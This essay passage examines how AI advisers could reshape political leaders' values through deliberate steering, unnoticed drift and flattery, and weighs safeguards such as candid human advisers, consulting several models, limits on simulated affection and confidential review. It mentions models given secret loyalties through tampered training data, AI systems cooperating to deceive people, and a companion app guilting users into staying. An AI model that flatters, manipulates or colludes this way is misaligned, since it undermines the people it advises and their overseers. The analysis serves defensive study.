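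*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be the first and easiest targets, because they expect AI to turn out well and feel attached to what they helped make. The essay supports this only with impressions of particular executives. Heads of AI companies may well be biased towards their own products, but unlike most prime ministers, they also employ researchers who look for deception in AI systems.

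The critic also objected that leaders who rely on a very capable adviser would be deferring to it rather than being persuaded by it. The distinction matters for deep values because people can defer to an adviser without changing what they want. A trade minister who accepts an AI system's forecast of steel prices still has the same goals as before, and can find a better forecaster if the forecasts turn out badly.

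Deference can turn into something closer to conversion when a person lets someone else choose their purposes, as when Bronfman apparently let Raniere decide what counted as good. A minister who asks an AI system which groups the government owes most to, and always adopts the answer, no longer makes a judgement that a deep value used to guide. If the answer changed, the minister's purpose would change too. The false accusation against the human adviser changes only the politician's belief about one person, but it is also dangerous because the politician then dismisses someone who might have objected to later changes.

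### Deliberate influence, drift and flattery

Someone may deliberately use an AI adviser to change a leader's values. A company could train its model to favour a doctrine, as Gab apparently did with Arya, or a foreign government could tamper with the training data to give a model secret loyalties. The model might also pursue aims that nobody gave it. Deliberate influence is the closest parallel to what Miss Lee and Raniere did, because someone or something is steering the conversation towards a particular outlook.

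Values could also drift without anyone intending it. Israelsen and colleagues found uneven advice on religion, but there is no evidence that companies planned it. A model might similarly give a little more weight to security than to liberty each time a minister asked about policing. A single answer would look reasonable, but after several years the minister might rank the two values differently and not know when the change happened.

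An AI adviser that flatters a leader hardens whatever values the leader already has, rather than changing them. Barnes warned that companies that train models on customers' approval would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if nobody intended to persuade anyone. A nationalist president advised by such a system would become more certain of nationalism.

Of the three, flattery has the best evidence. In Lee's exchange with Gemini, a president received an answer that suited his case. Flattery's effect on a leader would count as conversion only in Snow and Machalek's broader sense, and only if it made a marginal suspicion central to everything the leader did. But hardened values can do harm without conversion. In one trial, flattery from AI made dealing with other people feel harder, so a flattered leader may become less willing to listen to a colleague's objections.

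Researchers could partly distinguish these influences by asking a model the same policy question on behalf of users with opposing views. Answers that agree with each user suggest flattery, while answers that push all users in one direction suggest a bias in the model. Researchers would then need evidence from the company, such as the model's instructions and training data, to find out whether anyone intended the bias.

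### Safeguards and the conditions they would weaken

A candid human adviser would protect a leader's outside ties. The case of the student who left the Unification Church for his wife's sake suggests that one person may be enough. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people often repeated an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room gave it, but much less often when one other person dissented. Those experiments tested only what people said in public, not what they valued.

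A human adviser would need regular access to the leader, enough affection or respect to be heard, and a job that does not depend on agreeing with the leader. The adviser should also form opinions before consulting the model the leader uses, or the leader may hear the same advice from both. This safeguard can still fail, as it did for Bronfman's father.

Bryson (2026) argues in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that the more powerful a person is, the more they need to be part of a network that holds their power to account. A single brave friend is not enough, because a leader can stop listening to friends. A parliament, a court and a free press can still resist such a leader, as they did with Park.

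Consulting several independent models would weaken each one's influence and make it harder for a leader's staff to come to share a single outlook. Bryson tries several models when she uses AI for a hard question, preferably models from different countries with different sources of knowledge, just as she asks people from different fields. A minister who did this might notice that one model always put security first. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* also recommends that governments avoid large shared memories, through which copies of one model could coordinate.

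But several models can share a fault. If they all flatter, a slanted question will get several agreeable answers and leave the minister more confident. Asking each model for the opponents' best argument would also help, and Lee could have done this before he posted. The essay adds that AI systems might cooperate to deceive people, and that a politician faced with systems that disagree might just choose a favourite. The safeguard works best when someone has decided beforehand what to do if the models disagree.

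Limits on simulated affection would target the user's emotional bond with the adviser and the distress of giving it up. A company could stop its model from claiming feelings, confiding in users or making them feel guilty for leaving. Barnes reported that Replika had made users feel guilty to keep them talking. The four-week trial suggests that a cooler manner would reduce attachment.

Limiting an AI adviser's affection would not remove attachment altogether, because a leader may become devoted to an adviser that is always available and usually right. Politicians also seem to use general-purpose chatbots more than romantic companions, so a rule that covered only companions would miss most politicians. Companies would have to limit flattery too, for example by not training their models on users' approval alone, because even a cool, formal model can agree with everything a president says.

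Outside review would reveal the adviser's influence and weaken the secrecy that helped Choi, though not necessarily the leader's bond with the adviser. New Scientist obtained Kyle's ChatGPT records under Britain's freedom of information law. The government at first refused the request because the records would include both personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). A separate account for official work would solve that problem, although a leader who feared exposure could still use a private phone.

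Governments could not publish everything a president asks an AI about a war or a negotiation, and Bryson warns that leaders who use AI for sensitive work must consider espionage. A small panel with security clearance could read the records of these conversations instead. It could look for subjects on which the leader's view changed soon after the model's answers did. Zablocki proposed a similar test to tell obedient followers from sincere ones. The panel could also check whether the leader had begun to decide differently on matters the leader had never discussed with the model. If it found such a change, it would still have to judge whether the leader had been manipulated or had learned something, and a constitutional court might have no power to act in either case.
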